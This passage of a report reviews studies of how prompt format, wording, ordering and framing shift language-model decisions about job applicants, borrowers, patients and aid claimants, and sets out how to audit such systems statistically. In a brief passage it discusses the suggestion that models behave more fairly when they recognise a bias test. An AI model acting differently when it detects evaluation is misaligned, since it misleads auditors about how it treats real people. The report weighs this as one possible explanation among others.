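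To see whether this depended on the wording of the prompt or what it included, they tested variations on one model, GPT-3.5. They translated the instructions into another language and back, which replaced "teacher" with "educator" and "fit" with "suitability". They also dropped the request for a written summary, left out the interview transcripts, and moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. The differences between groups persisted each time and varied little more than expected by chance. The differences persisted even when the prompt told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination, although similar instructions had removed most of the differences in Tamkin and colleagues' test.

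The cutoff seemed to matter more than the wording. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the original applications and counted only a 5 as a success, Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and with a cutoff of 3 the groups were nearly equal. This can happen when one group's scores are more spread out than another's. The estimates are imprecise, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, an employer who tests a scoring system at one cutoff shouldn't assume the result holds at another.

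### Questions that look like a test of bias

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked whether models answer differently when a prompt resembles a test of gender bias. They gave six open models descriptions of people with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". Some prompts asked for the "word" that came to mind, others for the "gendered pronoun". Some contained an explicit instruction, while others were unfinished sentences.

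They measured the distance between the answers to two prompts as

½ × ( |change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"| )

A change from 70% "he", 20% "she" and 10% "they" to 30%, 20% and 50% would be a distance of 0.4, because 40% of the probability has moved. For most of the models, the average distance was around 0.5. Prompts that looked more like a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. The distance was larger when the researchers counted the pronouns that models chose than when they compared probabilities, since a small shift in probability can change which pronoun a model chooses. Gao and Kreiss also added references to gender to the prompts of two existing benchmarks. The bias scores changed significantly, and some reversed.

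Asking for a gendered pronoun differs from asking for a word, so a model's answers can reasonably differ too. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that models recognise when they are being tested. Training text that discusses gender bias could produce the same pattern.

*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests changes closer to pure formatting. The researchers gave 13 models multiple-choice questions from two fairness benchmarks: BBQ, which tests whether models rely on stereotypes, and Difference-Awareness, which tests whether they recognize when it is right to treat groups differently. They presented the answer options in 11 ways, such as with letters, numbers or bullet points, and asked for either the answer or the rationale first. They ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

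For every model and category of question, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from the prompt:

η² = variation between prompts / (variation between prompts + variation between reruns)

They conclude that prompt construction accounts for most of the variance. This is a weaker statement than it sounds. With 22 prompts and five runs of each, chance alone gives an average η² of 21/109, or 19%. A standard correction for this is 1 − (1 − η²) × 109/88, which changes the median results as follows:

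| Score | Reported share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, when the text contains the answer | 55% | 44% |
| BBQ, when the text leaves the answer open | 61% | 52% |
| Difference-Awareness, difference score | 90% | 88% |
| Difference-Awareness, context score | 85% | 81% |

The formula also compares variation between prompts only with variation between reruns, not with differences between models or groups. If a model gives nearly the same answers every time, η² can be close to 100% even if the prompt barely changes the score.

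The size of the scores is more informative than a change in their sign. In the most extreme BBQ example, GLM 4.7 Flash had a bias score of 0.122 on questions about physical appearance with one prompt and −0.002 with another. The second score is practically zero, so the model went from some bias to almost none. That still matters to an auditor, but it isn't a reversal, although Tang and colleagues report it as a 57-fold difference and a change of direction. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the BBQ scores furthest from zero and closest to zero never had opposite signs.

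However, current models weren't stable on everything. On one part of Difference-Awareness, GPT-5.5 scored between 0.26 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the prompt. Some of this variation may come from the order of answer and rationale, which affects whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested whether asking models for different kinds of judgment changes which groups they favour. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for charitable help with rent, medical bills or education, based on patterns in real crowdfunding campaigns, and gave the claimants names that signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

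The table shows how claimants did compared with white claimants. A positive number means better treatment.

| Claimants | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.07 |

Lukk concludes that the audit format changes the direction of bias, but the results support this only for Asian claimants, because the ranking result for Hispanic claimants could be due to chance. Even for Asian claimants, the 95% confidence interval for the rating starts at 0.005, just above zero. The effects are also tiny. A difference of 0.07 positions means an Asian claimant would lose about seven places in total over 100 rankings.

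When models divided money among appeals that were identical except for the names, nearly all gave everyone the same amount. The average gap between white and non-white claimants was $36, but it rose to $121 when the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious. The gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

Lukk argues that tests with identical appeals therefore understate bias, but chance may explain much of the increase. These averages ignore which group each gap favours, so random gaps in different models can't cancel out. Each model divided money in 120 of the less obvious race comparisons. If the amounts still varied by $1,000 after allowing for the claimants' situations, an unbiased model would have an average gap of roughly $100. When models split the money equally, the amounts barely vary, so chance produces almost no gap. Lukk didn't compare two sets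 of names from the same group, which would have shown how much of the $121 is noise.

The wording of the instructions had a clearer effect on the difference between people in need because of outside events and people whose own choices had caused the problem. With the basic instructions, the first group got a median of $165 more. Adding that priority should depend on who would benefit most raised this to $280, and asking who was most deserving raised it to $381. Naming a criterion changes the task, so some change in the amounts is reasonable, but an official could easily add such a phrase without expecting it to more than double the difference.

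### Current models on jobs, loans and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators care about. They used 12 invented applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave each application to five current models under 40 different names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes/no decisions, and ranked four applications at a time, with ties allowed. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for several follow-up tests.

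The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering three domains, three formats and four groups (women against men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones). With that many tests, one or two should look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. None of the 36 differences remained significant after the correction.

Even so, a small advantage in ratings for Black applicants may well be real. Black job applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half the advantage that Lukk found. In lending the difference was 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which would be significant if the study had run only one test.

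For yes/no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points, or about one decision in 600. This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it looks, because the study's design helped to make the gap small. With about 600 decisions for each race and a shortlisting rate of 56%, the standard error would have been around 3 points if the decisions had varied freely. It was below 0.2, so almost every application must have received the same decision whatever the name. Most of the 12 applications were probably clear cases, so the study provides little evidence about borderline applicants, whose results are the most likely to change.

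Having the model return its answer as a function call (structured output that software can act on directly) made no detectable difference either. The hiring gap was 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2.

The researchers compared these results with the effect of list order. Being listed first raised a person's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference could be due to chance, so the evidence supports the claim that position mattered about as much as any demographic detail, but not that it mattered more.

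Vohra and Ravikiran's results also cast doubt on Lukk's suggestion that the equal splits in Lukk's test may have occurred because models recognize a bias test when only the names differ, and behave better. In the newer study, the models ranked all four applications equally whenever only the names differed, but they did the same whenever only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. Treating otherwise identical applications identically would explain both results. Recognizing a test could also explain them, because when the researchers asked the models what the requests were for, they described both kinds as fairness tests 89% of the time.

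### A reversal that came from the test itself

With the original hiring instructions, the models slightly favoured Black applicants. With the first of two paraphrases tested, they appeared to rate Black applicants 0.32 standard deviations below white applicants. As mentioned earlier, this effect was false, and Vohra and Ravikiran traced it to mismatched applications.

The error came from the way the software paired names with applications. To save requests, the rewording test used only 120 of the 480 possible pairs per model. As a simplified example, suppose a program goes through 12 applications and 40 names in parallel, starting each list again when it runs out. Application 1 gets names 1, 13, 25 and 37, then 9, 21 and so on after the list of names restarts. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, application 1 gets only every fourth name. If the names rotate through white, Black, Hispanic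 and Asian, it will always have a white name.

In the actual test, Black names ended up on weaker applications. The last column below compares the applications themselves, using their ratings under the original instructions.

| Instructions | Rating with Black names | Rating with white names | Difference | Difference in the applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
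| First paraphrase | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Second paraphrase | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| First paraphrase, names redistributed | 3.23 | 3.17 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Second paraphrase, names redistributed | 3.27 | 3.24 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

Under the first paraphrase, differences between the applications account for almost all of the difference in ratings. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the first paraphrase changed the racial gap by −0.01 standard deviations. The reversal also disappeared when they reran the test with every group of names spread evenly over the applications.

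The second paraphrase had the same problem, but its first analysis gave an effect of only +0.01, probably because this analysis, unlike the other one, allowed for differences between applications. If the researchers had looked only at the final estimates, they could have concluded that one paraphrase caused discrimination and the other prevented it.

A simple check of whether each group received applications of the same quality reveals the mistake. More data from the same 120 pairs would only have made the false effect look more certain. The check matters most in small follow-up tests like this one, where researchers leave out some of the combinations from the main experiment.

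After the correction, the test rules out only fairly large effects of wording. The intervals for the two paraphrases extend to about 0.08 standard deviations, or a tenth of a rating point, which is as large as the racial differences Lukk found. The paraphrases were also mild. One asked the model to "score" an application's priority instead of "rate" it. Tamkin and colleagues' emotional and sloppy versions changed the wording much more.

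### Positive and negative phrasing

Presenting the same fact differently can also change a model's answer. *When Names Change Verdicts* compared three kinds of edit across 11 models and ten domains. The edits changed demographic details such as names, the prestige of a source, or the framing, as when "95% of patients survived" became "5% of patients died".

In finance, framing changed 20.4% of decisions and demographic details changed 4.7%. But the finance questions were about whether to buy, hold or sell shares in a company. The results for decisions about people were much lower:

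| Domain | Framing | Demographic details |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Hiring | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Healthcare | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Criminal justice | 1.8% | 3.7% |

The averages over the nine domains other than finance are 3.3% for framing and 1.9% for demographic details. Each percentage is based on about 110 pairs of prompts, so the difference in lending is four changed decisions versus none.

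All the figures in the table are below the study's 5% allowance for noise. The researchers estimated this allowance by changing punctuation or replacing a word with a synonym, so it includes small format effects as well as random variation. It also seems too high for lending, because if 5% of decisions there changed at random, the chance of seeing no changes in 110 pairs would be below 1%. The effect of framing on lending could therefore be real, although small.

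A follow-up with real criminal records found higher rates. When GPT-5.2 judged cases based on the COMPAS data, framing changed 16% of 50 decisions and demographic details changed 7.5% of 200. With so few cases, the difference between these two rates could be due to chance.

Like writing style, framing can create a gap between groups if their files tend to be phrased differently. For example, one branch of a bank might write "missed 2 of 24 payments" while another writes "made 22 of 24 payments on time".

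The study also restructured the question more thoroughly, so that the model only sorted the facts into categories and a fixed rule made the decision. In lending, the rule gave two points for good credit, one for stable employment and one for low debt, and approved anyone with at least two points. Using fixed rules reduced the overall flip rate for seven of nine models, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. In education, framing changed no decisions when models answered freely, but it changed 16.3% with the fixed rule. A rule like this can magnify small differences. If the model calls an applicant's credit "good" under one phrasing and "fair" under another, the applicant's score changes by two points.

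### Why the results disagree

One reason is that small gaps change direction easily. Suppose a model has an average gap between two groups, and each format moves the gap up or down at random, typically by 0.05 standard deviations. If g is the average gap, the chance that two formats favour opposite groups is

2 × Φ(g / 0.05) × [1 − Φ(g / 0.05)]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable is less than x standard deviations above its mean.

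| Average gap | Chance that two formats favour opposite groups |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | Below 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 49% |

The format has the same influence in every row, but a model with almost no average bias will switch which group it favours about half the time, while a strongly biased model will favour the same group every time. The models in the early studies, where the favoured group stayed the same, could therefore be just as sensitive to format as those in some newer studies, where it changed. For someone affected by the decision, the size of the gap between groups under each format matters more than whether the favoured group changes.

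Vohra and Ravikiran suggest another explanation, that Lukk's reversal came partly from forcing models to give different ranks to people who deserved equal ones. Lukk's instructions did not allow ties, but Vohra and Ravikiran's did. This probably made a big difference when the appeals were identical. In race comparisons of this kind, Lukk's models gave tied ranks only 6.8% of the time, compared with 100% in the newer study.

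But it can't explain the rest of the reversal, because models hardly ever gave ties under either set of instructions when the applications described different situations. In Vohra and Ravikiran's recalculation of Lukk's comparisons of this kind, Asian claimants still ranked 0.075 positions lower, a larger gap than the 0.050 for identical appeals.

The two studies also focused on different groups. Vohra and Ravikiran mainly tested whether the result for Black applicants reversed between rating and ranking, although Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. They later added 3,000 ranking requests and concluded that any hiring penalty for Black applicants was at most 0.052 positions, smaller than the 0.067 that Lukk reported for Asian claimants. Because these figures are for different groups, the newer study does not rule out the reversal that Lukk found.

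The study was also too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.067 positions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs a standard error of about the effect divided by 2.8, which here is 0.024. The standard errors for the planned ranking tests were about 0.09 in hiring, 0.05 in lending and 0.08 in triage, so the tests would have needed roughly 4 to 14 times as many rankings. The extra requests reduced the standard error for Black applicants in hiring to 0.027, which is nearly low enough.

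Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement. Gao and Kreiss tested models that are small and old by current standards, and GPT-5.5's BBQ scores varied less than those of many smaller models in Tang and colleagues' study. The type of question probably matters too, because a small change in the prompt should have more influence when the model has fewer relevant facts. A model asked which pronoun suits a person with long hair has little to rely on except associations with gender, while a loan application contains income, debts and a payment history.

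Vohra and Ravikiran partly tested these explanations by giving Lukk's original appeals to their five newer models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower, almost the same as in Lukk's study, and Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher. Both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no effect, but the estimates suggest that something about the aid requests produces the reversal and that it persists in newer models. About five times as many rankings would be enough to tell whether the penalty for Asian claimants is real in these models.

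## How should a decision system be audited when format matters?

An auditor's experiments support a claim only about the configuration and people tested, but auditors usually report a result about the model, for example that it favours women. Lukk compared earlier bias audits and found contradictory results even for the same models. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight recent models about 200 stereotypes of social groups. Five equivalent wordings of the question changed 17.1% of the answers. Across four kinds of task using the same stereotypes, which model was more biased changed in 9 of the 28 pairs. Agreeing with a stereotype isn't a decision about a person, but a company that chose between two vendors on such a test could pick either one, depending on the task.

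The problem also affects conventional models. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) studied predictions of public health care coverage and found that the same model could get very different fairness scores depending only on how it was evaluated. It recommends running every combination of reasonable choices and reporting all the results, a method from psychology called multiverse analysis.

An audit of one configuration gives some evidence about similar ones. A large gap between groups will usually keep its direction when the template changes, but a small one may not. To know how well a result applies to other formats, the auditor has to measure how much it varies between them.

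### The steps of an audit

1. **Record the deployed configuration.** Save the complete text that reaches the model for a sample of real cases, including hidden instructions and dates. Save the model version, the settings, the cutoff, and the rules for sorting, truncation and unreadable answers.
2. **List the alternative formats before running any of them.** Choose formats that an engineer could plausibly have used and that keep the same facts. Test truncation separately, since it removes facts.
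3. **Run the same people through every format.** If the system compares candidates, include the employer's real sorting order, because a random order would hide any gap that sorting causes.
4. **Run identical inputs again in every format** to measure the noise floor.
5. **Plant a disparity of known size** and check that the analysis finds it.
6. **Report flip rates, noise floors and approval rates for each group, and the gaps between groups, all with confidence intervals.** Include every format on the list.
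7. **Repeat the audit after any change to the configuration.** Vendors can update a model without changing its name, so repeat it at regular intervals too.

In step 1, the auditor needs to know which part of the output the software acts on. Gan and colleagues had models give both an answer and an explanation. Three of the tested models judged the explanations and found, by majority vote, that the answer and explanation conflicted in 34.2% of responses. A fair-sounding explanation is therefore weak evidence that the decision was fair.

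Step 4 can change the conclusion. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that assess call-centre workers, and measured how often the models' judgments changed when details that should be irrelevant changed. The rates were almost the same for Claude 3.5 Haiku (10.57%) and DeepSeek-R1 (10.88%). But when the input stayed identical, Haiku's judgments never changed, while 9.00% of DeepSeek's did, so most of DeepSeek's apparent unfairness could have been noise.

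The noise test also needs as many runs as the format test, because every extra run is another chance for an answer to change. Gan and colleagues compared three wordings with three identical calls. Varying the wording changed 10.5% of answers and repeating the same call changed 6.3%, so noise could account for more than half of the apparent effect.

The best way to divide a limited number of requests among templates depends on what the auditor wants to know. Gan and colleagues estimated each model's average bias over 360 templates using only 200 responses. The estimate was off by an average of 10.63 percentage points when all 200 responses came from a single template, and by 1.86 when they were spread at random over the templates. Balancing them across types of template reduced the error only slightly further, to 1.75. Spreading requests widely is therefore the best way to describe a model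 in general. But a loan applicant faces only one template, so an auditor of a deployed system should collect enough data on the lender's own format.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender's software uses JSON. The auditor picks five alternatives: a list, full sentences, JSON with the fields reversed, JSON with a reworded question, and a list with a reworded question. The test uses the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who have applied before. Running each record twice in each of the six formats takes 24,000 requests.

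If the model approves about half of the applicants, a change of format flips 15% of decisions, and a rerun flips 2%, these are the 95% margins of error, in percentage points:

| Result | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Noise floor of one format | ±0.6 |
| Flip rate between two formats | ±1.6 |
| Difference between men's and women's flip rates | ±3.1 |
| Statistical parity gap in one format | ±4.4 |
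| Change in that gap between two formats | ±3.4 |

The audit would measure flip rates well but gaps less well. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap from one format to another. To have the same chance of detecting a 2-point change, the auditor would need about 5,900 people in each group.

Comparing five alternatives with the deployed format also creates up to five chances of a false alarm. Using a 1% significance level for each comparison keeps the overall risk below 5%. The auditor should also interpret the range of results cautiously, because even if all six formats treated men and women alike, the smallest and largest gaps in a sample of this size would typically differ by about 3 points.

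A small measured gap doesn't prove that the true gap is small. To show that its gap is under 3 points, the lender needs the whole confidence interval to lie within 3 points of zero. A margin of error of 4.4 points is too wide for that, even if the measured gap is zero. Narrowing the margin enough would take more than 2,100 people in each group.

### Planting a disparity

An auditor can test whether the audit would have found a disparity of a given size by planting one in the data. In the lender's case, she can shuffle the labels "man" and "woman" in a copy of the results, which removes any real gap. She then changes 10% of the approvals in one group to refusals, which lowers that group's approval rate by 5 points, and runs the usual analysis. She repeats this a few hundred times with new shuffles and counts how often the analysis detects the gap. With 1,000 people in each group, it should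 do so about 61% of the time, so the audit would miss a 5-point gap about two times in five.

This only checks the statistics. To check the software as well, the auditor can add a real weakness, such as several missed payments, to the records of a randomly chosen group and see whether approvals fall. If they don't, the model may be ignoring that field, or the software may be dropping it before it reaches the model.

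Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in their medical triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 standard deviations from a planted 0.50, and 0.08 from a planted 0.10. The interval for the second estimate ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not be distinguished from zero. They say their method worked reliably for disparities of 0.25 or more, which is larger than the racial differences they were trying to confirm or rule out. Their planted disparities are therefore good evidence against large biases in triage but little evidence about small ones.

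### Choosing a format after seeing the results

Suppose a lender tries several formats and reports only the one with the smallest gap. If the measured gap averages 6 points across formats with a standard deviation of 3, and the results are independent and normally distributed, the smallest of ten is expected to be

6 − 1.54 × 3 ≈ 1.4 points

where 1.54 is how many standard deviations the lowest of ten random draws falls below the mean on average.

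The chosen format's expected gap among new applicants depends on how much of the variation between formats is real and how much is due to chance in the test. If r is the real share of the variance, the expected gap is 6 − r × 4.6.

| Formats tried | Smallest gap in the test | Gap among new applicants if half the variance is real | If none is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
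| 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6.0 |

The size of the test largely determines r. With 1,000 people in each group and a flip rate of 15%, chance alone would give the formats' gaps a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so most of an observed standard deviation of 3 points would reflect real differences between the formats. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and the lender would have no reason to think its chosen format was fairer than the others.

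In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) demonstrated the same problem with conventional models. They divided mortgage data from Boston into training and test sets in ten random ways and trained four kinds of model to treat men and women equally. Logistic regression had an average approval gap of 20.08%, about twice that of the others, but in its best division the gap was 6.74%, which made it look like the fairest of the four. On the German credit data, its gap averaged 9.22% and was 0.80% in the best division.

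A format with little influence on average can still help someone who is searching for a particular result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied researchers who use language models to label texts. By choosing among 18 models and a few paraphrases of the prompt, a researcher could find a false effect for 94.4% of hypotheses where no effect existed. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, but a researcher needs only one configuration that gives the desired answer. Choosing among models probably contributed a lot to the 94.4%, so a lender that varied only the template would have less scope to get the result it wanted.

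Registering the formats in advance, as Baumann and colleagues recommend, helps only if nobody has already tried them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes that anyone can run a released model privately and then "preregister" the analysis that worked. It proposes committing to a test before the next model is available and then running it on that model. A lender could commit to a test of its next software update in the same way. For a current system, the auditor could draw the alternative formats at random from a long list after the lender has committed to its own.

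### Searching for a fairer format

A lender could reply that it should look for a format with a smaller gap. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that equally accurate models often differ in their effects on groups, so a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find one that discriminates less. The same may be true of templates. If full sentences really give women a fairer chance than JSON, with no loss of accuracy, the lender should use them.

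Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out when such a search has gone on long enough. They retrained conventional models many times on credit, employment and housing data. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. They also proved that, with 95% confidence, the chance that the next try beats the best of t earlier ones is at most

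1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

This is 44% after ten tries and 11% after 60. Multiplying it by the smallest gap so far gives a limit on the expected improvement from another try. If the smallest of ten gaps is 1.4 points, an eleventh try should reduce it by at most 0.6 points on average. The limit is deliberately cautious, and it holds only if each try is an independent random draw from the same set of options. A lender could meet that condition by drawing formats at random, but not by adjusting each new template based on the last result. With a limited number of applicants, the method also requires an assumption about how much a selected gap tends to widen on new data.

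The lender could get the same 1.4-point gap from an honest search or a misleading one, so it needs to test the chosen format on applicants it didn't use to choose it. It can select a format using half of its applicants, then run that format and the original once on the other half. The new format is fairer if the gap stays near 1.4 points, but the improvement was chance if the gap returns to about 6. With a flip rate of 15%, having about 1,100 men and 1,100 women in the second half would give the lender an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 6-point gap and a 1.4-point one.

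The lender should also compare accuracy on the same people, because a format that approves everyone has no gap in approval rates. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) makes a related point about models that fit existing data perfectly but fail on new cases. If the chosen format fails on the second half and the lender tries another, that half is no longer independent, so the next test needs new people.

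### Testing validity without outcomes

Auditors often don't know which decisions were right. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an employer doesn't see how rejected candidates would have performed. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating pairs of résumés whose correct ranking they knew.

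The researchers started from 186 real job advertisements. For each job, a language model wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. The researchers made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding one to three that the employer would prefer. They also made equal pairs by rewording a résumé and giving the two copies names, awards or memberships that suggested different races or genders. Nine models could choose either candidate or decline to choose. A valid system would pick the stronger candidate in an unequal pair and decline to choose in an equal one.

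| Model | Picked the stronger, one difference | Picked the stronger, three differences | Picked the weaker, all unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | Below 1% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | Below 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 82% | 2% |

The last column, estimated from the paper's breakdown of errors, changes the comparison between the two Llama models. The smaller model picked the stronger candidate more often when the candidates had one difference, but over all unequal pairs it picked the weaker candidate about nine times as often as the larger model did. The larger model mostly declined to choose. An employer that sends undecided cases to a recruiter would be much better off with the larger model.

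When two candidates were equally qualified, most of the models still chose one of them more than 10% of the time. When the résumés explicitly stated race and gender, models wrongly preferred a white man in 14% of cases and candidates from the other groups in an average of 24%.

An auditor can run the same pairs through every format. If two formats give different answers about an unequal pair, at least one is wrong, and the auditor knows which. Flip rates alone can't show which answers are wrong. Castleman and colleagues tried three wordings of the prompt and got similar overall results, but individual answers may still have changed. They also randomised the order of the résumés, but it would be better to run each pair in both orders, since the models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the second résumé.

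The same idea works for loans. The auditor copies an applicant's record and adds a missed payment. If the model refuses the original and approves the copy, it has made a mistake, regardless of whether either applicant would have repaid the loan.

These tests are easier than real decisions. Accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers used anonymized résumés from Reddit, and by 6 points for jobs outside computing. The pairs also show only whether a model notices an extra qualification, not whether it sensibly weighs five years of experience against a degree, since neither candidate is clearly better in that case. A system that fails these tests should not be in use, but a system may still make bad decisions after passing them.

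### Averaging and training

If an audit finds that order or wording changes too many decisions, the deployer can run several versions and average the scores. If each format shifts an applicant's score up or down independently, averaging ten formats reduces the typical shift to 1/√10, or about a third, of its original size. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the formats share, so a gap that averages 6 points across formats will probably stay near 6 points.

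*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested averaging scores over different wordings of the same request on 2,780 journal articles, using 58 prompts and about 1.7 million requests to Gemma 3. The correlation between the model's scores and an expert's ranged from 0.176 to 0.279 depending on the wording. The best prompts for Gemma were almost the opposite of the best ones for a small ChatGPT model, so a deployer can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another. Averaging was a good strategy for all of the models. The expert scores came from one person, and an article's quality differs from a person's suitability for a job, but the same method would work for résumé scores.

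Order effects have been harder to remove. In the experiment by Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, telling a model to ignore the order did not reliably remove them. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that score several documents in one prompt, after which software keeps every document above a cutoff. It compared the documents kept under two random orders and measured what share of those kept at least once were kept both times. Five trained versions of a model ranked documents almost equally well, but this share ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

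The researchers compared averaging over ten orders with a new kind of training. The training shows the model the same documents in two orders and penalizes differences between the scores:

penalty = (score − target)² + λ × variance of the score across orders

Here λ sets how much consistency counts relative to accuracy. Without the first term, the model could minimize the penalty by giving every document the same score.

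| Method | Overlap | Documents replaced, if each order keeps 100 | Changed answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.44 | 39 | 22% |
| Average of ten orders | 0.71 | 17 | 16% |
| Ordinary training | 0.66 | 21 | 18% |
| Consistency training | 0.84 | 9 | 13% |

The last column comes from a separate task, in which another model answered questions using the highest-scoring documents. A third task was to choose the best and worst of several responses. Averaging was slightly more stable than consistency training on this task, but about two-thirds of the choices still changed under either method.

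Averaging over ten orders makes every decision cost ten times as much. Consistency training doesn't raise the cost per decision, but the deployer needs access to the model's weights, and the main model took about 90 GPU-hours to train. Many employers rent a commercial model and don't have that option. This study didn't involve ranking people, so the size of the benefit in hiring is unknown.

Scoring one résumé at a time is a simpler solution for many hiring tasks. In Frohmann and colleagues' test of relevance, a model that scored documents individually ranked them about as well as one that saw 20 together. When the job requirements are fixed, an employer should try this before paying to run the résumés in ten different orders. Field order and wording can still affect the scores.

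### Correcting gaps and referring cases

A deployer can also correct the gap between groups after the model has made its predictions. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) developed a way to do this for commercial models whose internal workings are hidden. They asked a model for the probability that a person had a high income, and for the person's likely sex or race if the income was high and if it was not. They then trained a small separate model on these probabilities to predict income while keeping the groups' results close together. The method worked on five datasets, including census incomes and COMPAS, though narrowing the gap usually reduces accuracy to some extent.

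The correction requires labelled records that include each person's group, and either the model's answer probabilities or a substitute for them. It also makes the system estimate a person's sex or race after the deployer has removed that field, which some applicants may reasonably object to. The small model learns from probabilities produced with one template, so changing the template could undo the correction, and the deployer would have to fit and test it again.

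Another remedy is to run each case in several formats and send it to a person when the decisions differ. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tested a similar idea on medical images. For each task and type of model, they trained 50 versions that differed only in their random starting values. Depending on the task and type, the versions disagreed on the diagnosis for between 1.2% and 50% of images. Accepting a diagnosis only when every model in a group agreed made the accepted diagnoses more accurate and usually more stable. But on chest X-rays, some errors remained because all of the models made the same mistake. A single language model could easily make the same mistake in every format too.

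Many cases may need review. In the lender's example with six formats, suppose that two formats disagree on 15% of applicants, averaged over all pairs. When the formats disagree about a person, at least a third of the pairs disagree (one format against five) and at most 60% do (three against three). The share of applicants with any disagreement must therefore lie between 0.15/0.6 and 0.15/0.333, or 25% and 45%. Using only two formats would reduce this share to 15% on average, but would miss some unstable cases. The lender should also check whether one group is referred more often, since a review takes time and the reviewer may have biases too.

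For records that are already in a table, a conventional model avoids most of these problems. In Xian and colleagues' test on census incomes, the corrected language model gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness when there were fewer than about 1,000 labelled records, but models trained directly on the table did better with somewhat more. A bank that uses a conventional model would still need to test for bias in its past decisions and for the disagreements between equally accurate models that Marx and colleagues described. An employer reading free-text résumés can't switch so easily, because a person or program must first turn the text into fields.

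## What can a person contest when format may have decided the outcome?

Suppose an applicant named Elena earns €1,900 a month and asks for a loan of €6,000. The lender's software turns her record into JSON, and a language model refuses the loan. If the software had used a plain list, the model would have approved it. Neither Elena nor the lender knows this, and the lender's letter gives the reason as "income too low".

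### A true reason that explains too little

The lender can test that reason by raising the income in Elena's record step by step, leaving everything else alone, until the model approves the loan. Suppose it does this with three templates:

| Template | Lowest income at which the model approves | Result at €1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | €2,050 | Refused |
| List | €1,850 | Approved |
| Sentences | €1,880 | Approved |

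With the JSON template, Elena would have got the loan if she had earned another €150 a month, so her income did matter. "Income too low" explains why the lender refused her but approved a similar applicant who earns €2,100. It doesn't explain why she failed with JSON when she would have passed with the other two templates.

The missing part affects what she should do next. If the lender changes its template before she earns €2,050, that income may no longer be enough. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on equally good models that behave differently. The fields that mattered often differ between such models, and advice like "earn €150 more" often works for one model and fails for another. Changing the template could have the same effect as changing the model.

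The stated reason may also have little to do with the decision. If the lender has the model write the explanation, it can contradict the model's answer. Gan and colleagues found this in about a third of responses.

### Data protection law in the EU

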